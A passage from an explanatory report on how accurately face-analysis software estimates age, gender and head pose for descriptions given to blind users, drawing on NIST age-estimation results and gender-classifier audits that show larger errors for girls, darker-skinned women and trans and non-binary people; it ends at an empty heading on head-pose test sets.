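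An MAE also gives a rough idea of how often a spoken decade will be wrong. Suppose people's ages are spread evenly through each decade. An overestimate of three years leaves a person of 44 in the forties, but it moves a person of 48 into the fifties. Three people in every ten are close enough to the boundary to cross it. The same reasoning applies to any error below ten years, so

share of wrong decades ≈ MAE / 10

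If ages were given by decade, such as "in his twenties", the median algorithm would be wrong for about three in ten young men and nearly half of women over 50. Regula's algorithm would be wrong for about a third or less of each group in the table. The formula slightly overstates the problem for the least accurate algorithms, because a 15-year error raises the result more than a 10-year error does, though both give the wrong decade.

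### When a teenager becomes an adult

A mean absolute error (MAE) of three years could mean that every estimate is off by about three years, or that many are accurate and a few are far off. The second pattern matters more to users, who may hear a schoolgirl described as a woman in her late twenties. NIST's "Challenge-25" results measure errors of this kind.

Hanaoka and colleagues define the false positive rate as the share of people under 18 whom the algorithm estimates to be 25 or older, which would let them past a shop's age check. The algorithm would have to overestimate a 17-year-old's age by more than seven years to make this error.

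A developer could lower this rate by making every estimate younger, so NIST also reports the share of adults an algorithm estimates to be under 25. That calculation weights every year of age from 18 to 71 equally. A perfect estimator would score 13%, because seven of those 54 years are below 25. One of Idemia's algorithms, idemia-002, scores 14% and estimates only 1.9% of 17-year-olds to be 25 or older, so its low false positive rate doesn't come from underestimating everyone's age. Viante's algorithm scores 3.6%, which means it estimates most people aged 18 to 24 to be 25 or older. Its false positive rate for 17-year-olds is 37%.

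Large overestimates of age are more common for girls than for boys. Among those aged 14 to 17 in the immigration-office photographs, 30 of the 33 algorithms have a higher false positive rate for girls. The exceptions are Daon's algorithm and both of Neurotechnology's. The gap can be large even in a good algorithm. Yoti's newest entry in the August 2025 edition, yoti-003, estimates that 0.8% of the boys and 5.6% of the girls are 25 or older.

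The differences by region of birth, which NIST uses as a stand-in for ethnicity, are larger still. These are the false positive rates for 17-year-olds:

| Region of birth | innovatrics-001, women | innovatrics-001, men | regula-000, women | regula-000, men | dermalog-001, women | dermalog-001, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Africa | 17% | 2% | 7% | 0.3% | 13% | 10% |
| West Africa | 22% | 6% | 9% | 3% | 7% | 9% |
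| Eastern Europe | 2% | 0% | 2% | 0% | 31% | 4% |
| East Asia | 1.4% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 0.2% | 14% | 7% |
| South Asia | 4% | 1.2% | 3% | 0.7% | 24% | 12% |
| South-East Asia | 1% | 0.3% | 2% | 1.1% | 20% | 10% |

Innovatrics's algorithm has one of the lowest average errors for women aged 18 to 30, at 2.5 years. But it estimates that about one in six 17-year-old women from East Africa, and more than one in five from West Africa, are at least 25. It made this error for none of the 17-year-old East European men.

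NIST prints this zero with a margin of ±0, which is too narrow. But even the smallest group of 17-year-olds has 316 images, and zero errors among 316 people is compatible with a true rate of at most about 1%. That is far below 17%, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference between the two groups.

Regula's algorithm shows the same pattern at a lower level. *Regula tops NIST facial age estimation benchmark in first appearance*, a 2025 article from the trade news site Biometric Update, reported that Regula ranked first for MAE across regions of birth. The algorithm still puts 9% of 17-year-old West African women at 25 or older.

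West African women have the highest rate of large overestimates at this age in 25 of the 33 algorithms, and East European men have the lowest, also in 25. This is the most consistent regional pattern, but dermalog-001 is a sharp exception. Its rate is highest for East European women, at 31%, and West African women have one of the lower rates.

### The 2026 results

NIST keeps adding algorithms, and large overestimates are becoming rarer. In the first results, from May 2024, the Challenge-25 false positive rate ranged from 4.7% to 35.3%, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric age estimation graduates with high marks from NIST ACCS*. These figures match NIST's averages for 17-year-olds across both sexes and all six regions. By August 2025 the lowest rate was 1.9%, from idemia-002.

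In May 2026 the lowest rate was 1.7%, plus or minus one percentage point, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. The drop from 1.9% is too small to mean anything. Dermalog, which achieved the 1.7% rate, had a much larger change, down from 15.2% with its January 2025 algorithm.

The same update included a new algorithm from Innovatrics with an MAE below 3.5 years for both East African men and East African women. Cognitec, a German company, also reduced its error for East African women. Both companies improved where earlier results were weak. But MAE and the false positive rate measure different things, as Innovatrics's earlier algorithm showed, so a lower MAE for East African women doesn't establish how many East African teenage girls the new algorithm still estimates to be 25 or older.

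### Who is made older and who younger

Mean error keeps its sign, so it shows whether an algorithm tends to overestimate or underestimate age. The table gives it in years for three algorithms on the immigration-office photographs, at ages 17 and 35. A plus sign means the algorithm overestimates age on average.

| Group | cyberlink-001, age 17 | cyberlink-001, age 35 | daon-000, age 17 | daon-000, age 35 | dermalog-001, age 17 | dermalog-001, age 35 |
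|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Asian women | +2.7 | −5.0 | +1.4 | −4.9 | +4.8 | −2.1 |
| West African women | +3.9 | −2.1 | +2.6 | −0.7 | +2.2 | −4.3 |
| East European women | +2.8 | −3.1 | +1.0 | −1.0 | +5.4 | −0.7 |
| East African men | +2.9 | −0.5 | +4.9 | +2.0 | +2.2 | +0.1 |
| East European men | +2.1 | −0.4 | +1.8 | +0.7 | +2.4 | −1.8 |

All three systems overestimate the age of 17-year-olds in every group. By 35, they underestimate the age of all the women and some of the men. They therefore make West African girls look older but West African women in their thirties look younger, so it would be wrong to say that they make West African women look older in general.

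The error gap between groups is sometimes large enough to change a description. Daon's algorithm overestimates the age of 35-year-old East African men by two years on average and underestimates the age of South Asian women of the same age by nearly five. For a man and a woman from these groups, the typical estimates would be 37 and 30, and a user who heard those numbers would probably picture two people with a noticeable age difference.

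Among 35-year-olds, Cyberlink and Daon both underestimate age most for South Asian women. Dermalog does so most for West African women, and idemia-001 for East European women. No group is safe from underestimation with every product, and users cannot tell which pattern applies to the app they are using.

### Explanations for the gaps

Hanaoka and colleagues expect the gaps to differ between algorithms, because developers train on their own collections of faces and many researchers believe that networks do worse on groups with few training examples. A comparison of two Neurotechnology algorithms supports the idea that the software causes the gaps. The October 2023 algorithm estimated the ages of 84% of 17-year-old West African men as 25 or older, and the July 2024 algorithm did so for 10%. For East Asian men of the same age, the rate barely changed, from 36% to 37%. Both algorithms were tested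 on the same photographs, so the faces alone can't explain the original 84%.

The company may have added West African faces to its training data, but it may instead have changed the network or applied a correction to the output. NIST can't check because it tests the code without seeing inside it. A general shortage of African faces in the training data also doesn't explain some results well. Innovatrics's algorithm estimates that 22% of 17-year-old West African women are 25 or older, compared with 6% of 17-year-old West African men. The shortage would have to be mainly of West African women's faces, or something else must also contribute to the errors.

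Make-up could explain both the overestimates for girls and the underestimates for adult women, since it can make a teenager look older and a woman of 50 look younger. It could also help explain why so many algorithms have higher false positive rates for girls. But NIST has no record of who wore make-up and didn't measure its effect. Make-up also can't easily explain why Innovatrics overestimates the ages of African girls most while Dermalog overestimates those of East European girls most, since both algorithms received the same photographs.

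Differences in how skin ages probably account for part of the larger error in older people. Hanaoka and colleagues point out that the visible signs of ageing vary more between people as they get older. By 65, one person may have decades of sun damage and another hardly any, so an algorithm can't determine their exact ages from their faces. This variation sets a lower limit on the error, but most products are well above it. For women aged 51 to 80, the MAE is 3.1 years for incode-001 and 12.3 years for youverse-000 on the same kind of photograph, so most of youverse-000's error must come from the software. A likely reason, NIST suggests, is that companies selling age checks concentrate on young faces.

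A network trained mostly on one population could also underestimate the ages of adults from another in which wrinkles appear later. That would fit the results for South Asian women, though NIST's evaluation doesn't test this explanation.

The last explanation is statistical. A network that is unsure of an age makes smaller errors on average if it moves its estimate towards the ages that were common in training. Suppose the training ages have a mean *m* and a standard deviation *s*, and that a face suggests an age *c* with a typical error of *n* years. If both spreads follow a bell curve, the estimate with the smallest average squared error is

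estimate = *m* + *k*(*c* − *m*), where *k* = *s*² / (*s*² + *n*²)

With *m* = 35 and *s* = 12, a face that is fairly easy to read (*n* = 5) gives *k* = 0.85. A face that suggests 17 then gets an estimate of about 20, and one that suggests 65 gets about 61. For a face that is harder to read (*n* = 8), *k* falls to 0.69 and the estimates become about 23 and 56. The formula therefore predicts that the network will overestimate the ages of young people and underestimate those of old people, and that both errors will be larger for any group whose faces are harder for it to read.

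Cyberlink's results for West African women show a similar pattern. The mean error is +3.9 years at age 17, zero at 28, −2.1 at 35 and −3.4 at 45. The same mechanism would explain how one group can have both the largest overestimates in its teens and large underestimates later.

Some groups seem to have an error of their own on top of the general pull towards the middle, most plausibly because of uneven training data. If the pull explained everything, the underestimate for South Asian women would keep growing with age, but it stays at about five years from 35 to 45 and shrinks to four by 52. For East European men, the same algorithm's mean error stays within half a year of zero at nearly every age from 28 to 52. The pull alone also can't explain why Daon's algorithm overestimates the age of one group at 35 and underestimates that of another.

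Error also varies between individuals for reasons unrelated to these groups. NIST bought 1,991 self-portraits by the artist Noah Kalina, who has photographed himself every day since 2000, holding the camera the same way each time. The first six algorithms NIST tested nearly always overestimated his age, often by about five years, and the error persisted as he aged. Across all 33 algorithms, his MAE ranged from 3.0 to 10.8 years. Hanaoka and colleagues don't know why. A user who photographs a friend again may therefore just get the same error.

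### From office portraits to the street

Everyone in NIST's photographs knew that an official was taking their picture. They stood close to the camera and looked towards it, and most were alone in the frame. Even the border photographs, which generally produce larger errors, show people cooperating with an officer. A passer-by photographed in the street may be walking, looking down at a phone or half hidden behind someone else. NIST's figures don't measure the error on such images, and it would be unwise to estimate it by adding a year or two to the MAE.

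An algorithm's error can vary widely between NIST's own collections. For people aged 18 to 24, the algorithm from Brno University of Technology has an MAE of 2.8 years in the arrest photographs, 3.7 in the immigration-office photographs and 10.5 in the visa photographs. All three collections are official portraits, yet the error nearly quadruples from the first to the last. A change to candid photographs could increase the error by as much or more, and it might affect some products much more than others.

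The gaps between groups can also change with the type of image. Among teenagers in the immigration-office photographs, dermalog-001 overestimates age most for East European women, but among 15- to 18-year-olds in the border photographs, it does so most for West African men. You therefore can't safely use a ranking of groups from one type of image to predict who will get the worst descriptions in another.

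The people in NIST's regional comparison also differ from those a user meets, since all of them had dealings with US immigration officials. The records contain sex and place of birth but no information about disability, facial differences or gender identity, so the results can't show whether age estimates are worse for people with facial scars or for transgender men. The immigration-office photographs also include no one in glasses, though many of the people a user meets will be wearing them.

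## How often is gender wrong, and for whom?

In tests between 2017 and 2021, commercial gender classifiers mislabelled very few light-skinned men, but the worst of them mislabelled a third of dark-skinned women. They also mislabelled every non-binary person, because they had no category for them. Better training can reduce the errors on dark-skinned women, but it can't add the missing category.

### Gender Shades

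Until 2018, testers rarely published more than one accuracy figure for men and one for women. In 2015, NIST found that nine algorithms were between 1.8 and 12.5 percentage points less accurate on women's faces than on men's. It also compared people from ten places, but none were in Africa or the Caribbean.

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) looked at sex and skin type together. They first examined two existing image sets, Adience and IJB-A, a US government collection of 500 public figures. About 86% of the people in Adience and 80% of those in IJB-A had lighter skin. Only 4.4% of the people in IJB-A were darker-skinned women, so a classifier could misclassify all of them and still score above 95%.

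Buolamwini and Gebru built their own set, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries because many of the members were women and because most people there have either quite dark or quite light skin. Three annotators labelled the portraits, and a dermatologist decided the final skin type. The annotators judged gender from each person's name, title and appearance. Buolamwini and Gebru then merged the six Fitzpatrick skin types into "lighter" (I to III) and "darker" (IV to VI), because anyone judging skin from a photo can easily be off by one type.

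In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through gender classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese service Face++. They included Face++ because earlier research had found that face recognition software from Asia and from the West each did better on local faces. The table gives the share of each group that the services mislabelled:

| Service | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Everyone |
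|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the set but accounted for 61 to 72% of the errors. Chance can't explain this difference. Microsoft's error rate on the set's darker-skinned women, of whom there were about 271, was 20.8%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 16 to 26%. It made no errors on about 385 lighter-skinned men, for whom the upper end of the interval is 1%.

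Microsoft's error rate was 10.7% for all women, but 1.7% for lighter-skinned women and 20.8% for darker-skinned women. Results broken down by sex alone would not have shown this difference.

A user who hears a label needs to know how often that label is right, which is a separate matter from how often each group gets a wrong one. Face++ labelled about 820 of the parliamentarians male, and about 120 of these were women, so "male" was wrong roughly one time in seven. "Female" was wrong only about one time in 90. Among darker-skinned people, "male" was wrong nearly one time in four. (Anyone checking these figures should know that the paper's results table appears to swap the names of the two measures. Its numbers add up only if the row headed "PPV", or positive predictive value, gives the share of each group that the service labelled correctly.)

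Microsoft and Face++ returned only a gender label, but IBM's service also returned a confidence score. The scores were close to 1 for lighter-skinned people of both sexes but ranged from about 0.75 to 1 for darker-skinned women. Developers could have used these lower scores as some sign that the software was weaker for that group.

### How the companies responded

All three companies released new versions within seven months of the audit. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, ran the same portraits through them in August 2018 and added two companies that the first audit had not covered, Amazon and Kairos. These are the error rates for darker-skinned women:

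| Service | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |

Amazon's system had an overall error rate of 8.7% but made no mistakes on lighter-skinned men. Raji and Buolamwini argue that publicly naming companies pushed them to fix their products. The timing supports this, and IBM and Microsoft both mentioned *Gender Shades* when they announced their updates. The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker evidence, because nobody had measured their systems in 2017 and they may have been improving as well.

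IBM repeated the audit with its new version on a similar set of portraits and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, compared with the 17.0% that the outside auditors found. The difference came largely from the scoring. IBM counted only the faces for which its software was at least 99% confident, while the auditors counted every face and used whichever label scored higher.

Both methods are legitimate, but they apply to different products. IBM's figure would suit an app that labels gender only when the score is above 0.99. An app that always gives a label would have an error rate closer to the auditors' figure. If darker-skinned women still got lower scores than other people, the 99% rule would probably also leave them unlabeled most often, and IBM's error rate doesn't count those cases.

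Qiu, Albiero and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* that newspapers reported the *Gender Shades* audit as a finding about face recognition, which compares two photos to decide whether they show the same person. The audit tested gender classification. The complaint is fair, but it doesn't weaken the findings for person-description systems, since a system that describes someone as "a woman" is classifying gender.

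### The same services on police-style photographs

The auditors hadn't given the set of portraits to any company before the second test, but a company could have rebuilt it, because the portraits are on public websites and *Gender Shades* explains where they came from. Training on the rebuilt set would have improved the company's score on these 1,270 people much more than on anyone else.

Qiu and colleagues tested newer versions of Microsoft's and Amazon's services, along with a classifier of their own, on the parliamentary portraits. Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 31.4% to 3.3%, and Microsoft's was 4.1%. Microsoft's highest error rate was 6.6%, for darker-skinned men. The researchers' own classifier, which was not trained on the portraits, mislabelled 19.6% of the darker-skinned women, about the same share as Microsoft's service had in 2017.

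They then turned to MORPH, a collection of mugshot-style photos with controlled lighting and a plain grey background. They used about 127,000 images of 26,000 people. The error rates were:

| Classifier | African American women | White women | African American men | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 3.7% | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Amazon | 7.1% | 2.1% | 1.9% | 0.5% |
| Qiu and colleagues' own | 17.2% | 7.8% | 1.6% | 0.7% |

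Amazon's error rate for African American women in the mugshots is about twice its rate for darker-skinned women in the portraits. Training on the portraits could explain the gap, but the mugshots may also be harder to classify. Either way, much of the improvement carried over to new faces. The errors still follow the 2017 pattern, and Microsoft's rate for African American women is about 18 times its rate for white men.

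For some people, the error persists across photos. Microsoft's service got the gender wrong in at least half of the photos for 150 of the 5,929 African American women, including 30 for whom it was wrong in every photo. Among the 8,835 white men, the corresponding numbers were 16 and 6. As with age, a second photo of the same person may repeat the error.

These figures are for software that is now at least five years old. IBM stopped selling face analysis in 2020. Microsoft has removed gender prediction from its public service, so outsiders can no longer use that service to check the gender descriptions that Seeing AI's users hear.

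### Why darker-skinned women?

The cause could lie in the photo, in the face or in how the developer built the software.

Poor exposure of dark skin could give a classifier less information. The African portraits in *Gender Shades* were also generally of lower quality than the European ones. Buolamwini and Gebru repeated their analysis on the 437 South African portraits alone to separate the effect of the photos from that of the faces. These portraits were sharp and consistently lit, and showed people with a wide range of skin types.

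The gap remained within South Africa's parliament, where the three services mislabelled between 24 and 36% of the darker-skinned women and none of the lighter-skinned women. There were only about 27 lighter-skinned women, but even the upper end of the confidence interval for their error rate, about 12%, is well below 24%. Differences between parliaments' photographers therefore can't explain most of the gap, though poor exposure of dark skin in photos from the same parliament could still contribute.

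The later improvements also suggest that the camera was not the main cause of the errors. Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women fell from 20.8% to 1.5% on the same portraits, so most of the portraits must have contained enough information for a correct label.

In a follow-up to *Gender Shades*, Muthukumar and colleagues tested another possible cause of the errors besides the camera, skin colour itself. According to Qiu and colleagues, these experiments showed that skin type alone had very little effect on the label. Muthukumar's team then used a technique for finding the features that decide a network's answer, which pointed to the shape of the lips, eyes and cheeks, and to lip and eye make-up.

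This fits a caution in *Gender Shades* that darker skin might not be the whole cause, but might go together with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training data. A network that has learned what women look like mainly from light-skinned film stars may give too much weight to the features and make-up common among them.

However, make-up alone doesn't determine the label. *How Computers See Gender* (Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker, 2019) describes a photo of a transgender woman in fuchsia lipstick that Microsoft's image-labelling service tagged "boy".

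The evidence on hair is mixed. According to Scheuerman and colleagues, Muthukumar's team found that hair length didn't predict whether a classifier would be right. Qiu and colleagues thought that unusual hair length and poor exposure might explain why all three of their classifiers got some photos wrong, but they were commenting on a few examples and didn't test the idea. Hair may affect some products' results more than others', because cropping a photo tightly around the face removes most of the hair.

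Some of the difference in error rates between men and women could come from the threshold for labelling a face "male". In 2017, Face++ mislabelled 21.3% of women and only 0.7% of men. If its developers had required stronger evidence before the software output "male", it would have mislabelled fewer women and more men. But the same threshold applied to lighter- and darker-skinned women, and Face++ mislabelled 6.0% of lighter-skinned women and 34.5% of darker-skinned women. The software must have been worse at distinguishing darker-skinned women from men in the first place.

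The remaining explanation is training data, which the companies favoured. IBM and Microsoft both suggested that training on more varied faces had improved their products, and IBM built its Diversity in Faces collection to address the weaknesses that the audit had exposed. But none of the companies published enough detail for outsiders to separate the effect of the new faces from that of other changes to the software.

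Developers can overlook the problem if they test a classifier only on photos from the collections used to train it. Qiu and colleagues trained their own classifier on about 466,000 images from eight collections, including IMDB-WIKI, UTKFace and several sets of Asian faces, and weighted the images so that men and women counted equally. It was 96.25% accurate on photos held back from those collections, but it mislabelled about one in five darker-skinned women in the parliamentary portraits. Balancing the sexes hadn't been enough, and testing on the held-back photos couldn't reveal this because they had the same gaps as the training data.

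The most likely explanation for the gap involves both training data and face shape. When certain faces are scarce in the training data, a network learns too narrow a range of women's faces, and it makes errors on women whose lips, eyes or cheeks fall outside that range. Testing this properly would require training the same network on different sets of faces and changing nothing else.

### When people state their own gender

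In all these tests, someone other than the person in the photo supplied the gender label. Scheuerman and colleagues instead used labels people had chosen for themselves. They collected 2,450 public Instagram photos, 350 for each of seven hashtags: #woman, #man, #transwoman, #transman, #agender, #genderqueer and #nonbinary. Each photo had to be clear and show a single face, with at least three-quarters of it visible.

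They ran the photos through four commercial gender classifiers. The table gives the share that each one mislabelled:

| Hashtag | Amazon | Clarifai | IBM | Microsoft | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| #woman | 0.6% | 4.9% | 1.4% | 0.0% | 1.7% |
| #man | 4.6% | 1.7% | 2.6% | 0.6% | 2.4% |
| #transwoman | 9.4% | 22.6% | 5.7% | 12.9% | 12.7% |
| #transman | 38.3% | 24.0% | 28.6% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
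| #agender, #genderqueer, #nonbinary | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The services mislabelled trans men about twelve times as often as people who used #man, and trans women about seven times as often as people who used #woman. The first two rows only roughly represent cisgender people, those whose gender matches the sex recorded at their birth, because many trans men also use #man and many trans women use #woman.

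The 100% in the last row follows from the two-category scheme and would be true without any test. Scheuerman and colleagues had also reviewed the documentation of ten services and found no gender classifier with a third category. Google's service offered no gender classifier.

The services' most common mistake in Scheuerman and colleagues' study was to label trans men as women, whereas in *Gender Shades* they mostly mislabelled women as men. #woman had the lowest error rate of all the hashtags. Scheuerman and colleagues suspect that the male faces used in training were less varied than the female ones, so the software accepted a narrower range of faces as men. They couldn't inspect the training data, and the explanation fits poorly with the 2017 *Gender Shades* results, in which the services classified many women's faces as male. People who tag their selfies #woman may also present themselves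 in a more conventionally feminine way than the members of parliament pictured in *Gender Shades*.

The 29.5% error rate comes from photos tagged #transman and can't be taken as the rate for trans men in general. People who use the hashtag have chosen to be public about being trans, and some were posting about the early stages of their transition. Other trans men may look different and have different error rates. The researchers destroyed the photos to protect the people in them, so nobody can repeat the test on newer software. Still, all four services had much higher error rates for trans people, and the choice of hashtag is unlikely to explain all of so large a difference.

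These errors would barely affect an overall accuracy figure. In a group of 1,000 people that includes three trans men, three trans women and four non-binary people, a classifier with the average error rates from the table would mislabel about five of those ten people and about 20 of the other 990. Including the ten raises the overall error rate from about 2.0% to 2.6%, a change that a buyer comparing products would probably ignore.

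The confidence score can also mislead. Scheuerman and colleagues include a sample output in which IBM's software labels a photo of the kind people post under #agender "female", with a score of 0.9999. Such a score means only that the software rated "female" far more likely than "male".

### Can a face show gender at all?

Two papers from 2018 argue that the task itself is flawed. *The Misgendering Machines* (Keyes, 2018) examined how 58 papers on gender classification, published between 1995 and 2017, defined gender. About 95% of them treated it as having exactly two categories, 72% as something that cannot change, and 60% as a matter of visible physical features, a figure that rose to 82% among the papers devoted mainly to gender.

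Most of the remaining papers never discussed the point. In one, the engineers found a face labeled "female" and wrote that they suspected "a man in a wig", apparently without considering that the label might be right.

Keyes argues that software built on these three assumptions will misclassify trans and non-binary people more often than other people, because they are counterexamples to all three. Keyes doesn't accept that this is just the ordinary error rate that every algorithm has, because the errors fall mainly on one small group that official records, forms and public buildings already fail to accommodate.

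The survey is good evidence of how engineers thought about gender, but it doesn't establish what their networks learned. A network uses any features that predict the labels, including make-up and hair, regardless of what its developers believe about bones.

Hamidi, Scheuerman and Branham interviewed 13 trans people, three of whom worked in technology, for *Gender Recognition or Gender Reductionism?* Five participants objected that gender is internal and that no set of outward features reveals it. One of the technologists said that more categories wouldn't help, because the mistake is trying to read gender from appearance at all. Others pointed out that make-up, hormones or surgery can change a person's appearance, but that bone structure mostly can't be changed.

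This argument contains a stronger and a weaker claim. The stronger one is that a face tells you next to nothing about a person's gender. The Instagram results contradict it, since the services agreed with about 98% of the people who used #man or #woman. The weaker claim is that a face doesn't determine gender, so some errors will remain however good the software becomes. That is correct, and it can be put exactly. For each image, the best a classifier can do is choose the most common gender among people who look like that. Its accuracy therefore can't exceed

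highest possible accuracy = Σ P(image) × max P(gender | image)

where the sum runs over all images and the maximum is taken over all genders. Suppose 100 people look alike in their photos, and 90 are women, six are men and four are non-binary. The best answer for all of them is "woman", which is right 90 times. More training data can't improve on this, because the photos contain nothing that separates the other ten people from the 90. A third category wouldn't help those four non-binary people either, since "woman" would still be the best guess for each of them.

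So the weaker claim is enough to show that gender classification has a built-in error, which affects people whose gender differs from what their appearance suggests to others. It does not show how large the error is or whether it matters for a given use.

### What would a passer-by say?

A good reply extends the case for apparent age to gender. A sighted companion would say "a woman" about the person at the next table without asking her, and nobody would think the companion was claiming to know her inner identity. On this view, the word describes her appearance, so the right reference label is apparent gender. A classifier that outputs "woman" for a trans man would then have made no mistake if nearly everyone in the room would have said the same.

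The company Clarifai named its gender output "gender appearance" and gave it the values "masculine" and "feminine", according to Scheuerman and colleagues.

Hamidi and colleagues' interviews don't address this reply. They asked 13 people about gender classification in marketing, security and robots, and none could think of a benefit to its users. The examples didn't include describing a room to someone who can't see it, which some participants might have judged differently.

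The reply does not excuse the errors in *Gender Shades*, though. Buolamwini and Gebru used "female" for members of parliament whom people perceive as women, with names and titles as further evidence. A passer-by would have classified nearly all of them correctly, so when IBM's software labelled a third of the darker-skinned women as men, it was wrong about their appearance too.

No one knows how often strangers would misgender the trans people in the photos Scheuerman and colleagues used, because the study didn't ask strangers to judge them. Classifiers mislabelled 29.5% of the trans men, and strangers might have mislabelled as many or far fewer. Interviews with 13 participants suggest that how often strangers make this mistake varies a good deal from person to person. Two said that people who meet them usually get their gender right, though callers on the phone sometimes don't. Three non-binary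 participants said that strangers never get it right, so for them a classifier would repeat a mistake that strangers already make.

Software and passers-by probably judge gender differently because they use different evidence. Keyes, citing sociological research, notes that people judge one another's gender from posture, clothes and voice, and only afterwards justify the judgement by pointing to the body. A dedicated pipeline processes only a cropped image of the face. Scheuerman and colleagues mention a photograph of an agender person, someone who has no gender, in a T-shirt that read "not cis". The shirt would have given a passer-by who read it a strong hint about the person's gender, but three of the services classified the person as male and Amazon's as female.

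That disagreement is also a problem for the reply that "woman" reports something anyone could see. If it did, different products should mostly agree. They do for most people, but not for those whose appearance is less conventional. For example, IBM's service labelled a man in drag female, while Microsoft's labelled him male. Passers-by would disagree about some of these people too, and a user who hears only one product's answer can't tell that others might see the person differently.

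Clarifai's software gave one photo of a young woman beside a statue a score of 0.500002 for female and 0.49997 for male. An app that passes on only the higher-scoring label would call her "a woman" as confidently as it would anyone else, while a sighted companion that undecided would probably say they weren't sure.

Brubaker, one of the researchers behind the Instagram test, rejects the passer-by standard. In University of Colorado Boulder's *Facial recognition software has gender problem* (2019), he calls the belief that you can tell a stranger's gender in the street "a really quaint idea from the '90s". His claim is more convincing about what people know than about what they do, since most people still form an impression of a stranger's gender and use it when they describe someone.

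Whether a gender label counts as wrong also depends on what it is for. VentureBeat's *A transgender AI researcher's nightmare scenarios for facial recognition software* reports that some ticket machines in Berlin used gender classification to give women a discount on International Women's Day. A trans woman whom the machine classified as male would have missed a discount meant for her, even if the label matched her appearance. Judging a label by what a passer-by would say makes more sense when software describes a stranger to a blind user, provided the user understands that the label only reports how someone looks. "A woman in her forties" doesn't make that clear. Scheuerman and his co-authors would rather have software name visible details such as "long hair" or "make-up" and leave the guess about gender to the listener.

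## How accurate is head pose, and is it equally accurate for everyone?

On standard test images, a good recent network estimates a head's yaw with an average error of three to four degrees. In a harder test by NIST, most products had a typical error of eight degrees or more. Nobody seems to have published these errors broken down by sex, age or ethnicity, so it is still largely unknown whether head pose estimates are equally accurate for everyone.

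### "Is that person facing me?"

Blind people mostly need head pose to answer one question: is that person facing me? The answer helps them judge whether a stranger is talking to them, or whether this is a good moment to start a conversation. (Yaw can also affect the rest of a description, since age estimates may get worse as a head turns.)

Microsoft researchers built PeopleLens, a headset that helps blind children in social situations like these. When the wearer turns towards someone whose face is stored in the system, a voice that seems to come from where the person is standing says their name.

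In *Accessing Passersby Proxemic Signals through a Head-Worn Camera*, Lee, Sato and colleagues (2021) examined whether software could work out a passer-by's position, distance and head pose from a camera on the user's head. They analysed images from a study with 10 blind and 40 sighted participants. The task is hard because the camera moves with every step and the passer-by may be far away.

Head pose is the direction of the head, gaze is the direction of the eyes, and neither shows for certain what a person is paying attention to. Someone can be reading a sign behind the user while facing them, or glance at the user with their head turned 30 degrees away. Head pose alone therefore can't support a description such as "a man is looking at you."

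### Fitting a head, or predicting the angles

A program that fits a generic head to a face's landmarks starts with the positions *X*ᵢ of the same landmarks on the generic head. It tries a rotation *R* and a position *t*, calculates where each landmark would then appear in the photo, and adjusts both until the calculated points lie as close as possible to the detected points *p*ᵢ. In symbols, it minimises

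Σᵢ ‖*p*ᵢ − π(*R* *X*ᵢ + *t*)‖²

where π stands for the camera's projection of a point in space onto the flat picture.

The result depends on how well the generic head matches the real one. Suppose the tip of the nose is a distance *d* in front of the eyes. When the head turns, the tip moves sideways relative to the eyes by *d* × sin(yaw). If the generic head has a nose of length *d*₀, a program that used only this cue would get

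sin(estimated yaw) = (*d*/*d*₀) × sin(true yaw)

For a person whose nose projects 20% less than the generic one, a true yaw of 18 degrees would give an estimate of about 14. Real programs use more landmarks, which reduces this error. Some also use a 3D face model, made of an average head plus adjustable variations learned from scans, to adjust the shape of the head along with its direction.

Fitting can also give the wrong answer about who is facing whom, because it measures the head's angle relative to the direction in which the camera points. Someone near the edge of a wide picture who is looking straight at the camera can therefore get a yaw of 30 degrees. The developer has to correct for the person's position in the picture before the app labels them "turned away".

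Hopenet, which Ruiz, Chong and Rehg introduced in 2018, is one of the networks that predict head rotation directly. It estimates each angle much as DEX estimates age, by averaging over narrow bins. Direct prediction works better when hair or a hand hides some of the landmarks. But it needs training images with known angles, and those angles often come from fitting a 3D face model.

### Trouble near profile

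Yaw, pitch and roll describe a rotation as three turns in a fixed order, and this description becomes ambiguous near profile. When someone in full profile nods, their head rotates within the plane of the picture, as a front-facing head does when it tilts towards a shoulder. With the usual order of turns, pitch and roll then rotate the head about the same line, so only the difference between them affects the head's position. A pitch of 20 degrees with no roll is the same position as a pitch of 30 degrees with a roll of 10. If a network outputs the second pair and the label holds the first, the tester records two errors of 10 degrees for a perfect estimate.

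Pitch and roll become unstable well before yaw reaches 90 degrees. A small head movement can change either value by up to 1/cos(yaw) times the size of the movement. This factor is 2 at a yaw of 60 degrees, nearly 6 at 80 and more than 11 at 85. Yaw is steady when the person is roughly facing the camera, so the instability has little effect on the description "facing you". But it distorts published averages over all three angles and makes the tilt value for a head in profile nearly meaningless.

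Newer networks avoid the problem by outputting the rotation in another form. Hempel, Abdelrahman and Al-Hamadi's 6DRepNet (2022) produces six numbers, which make up two columns of a three-by-three rotation matrix, and calculates the third column from them. Testers can also replace the three separate errors with the single smallest turn that would bring the estimated head into line with the labelled one:

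error = arccos((trace(*R*₁ᵀ*R*₂) − 1) / 2)

Here *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the two rotation matrices, and the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal.

### Accuracy on the standard test sets

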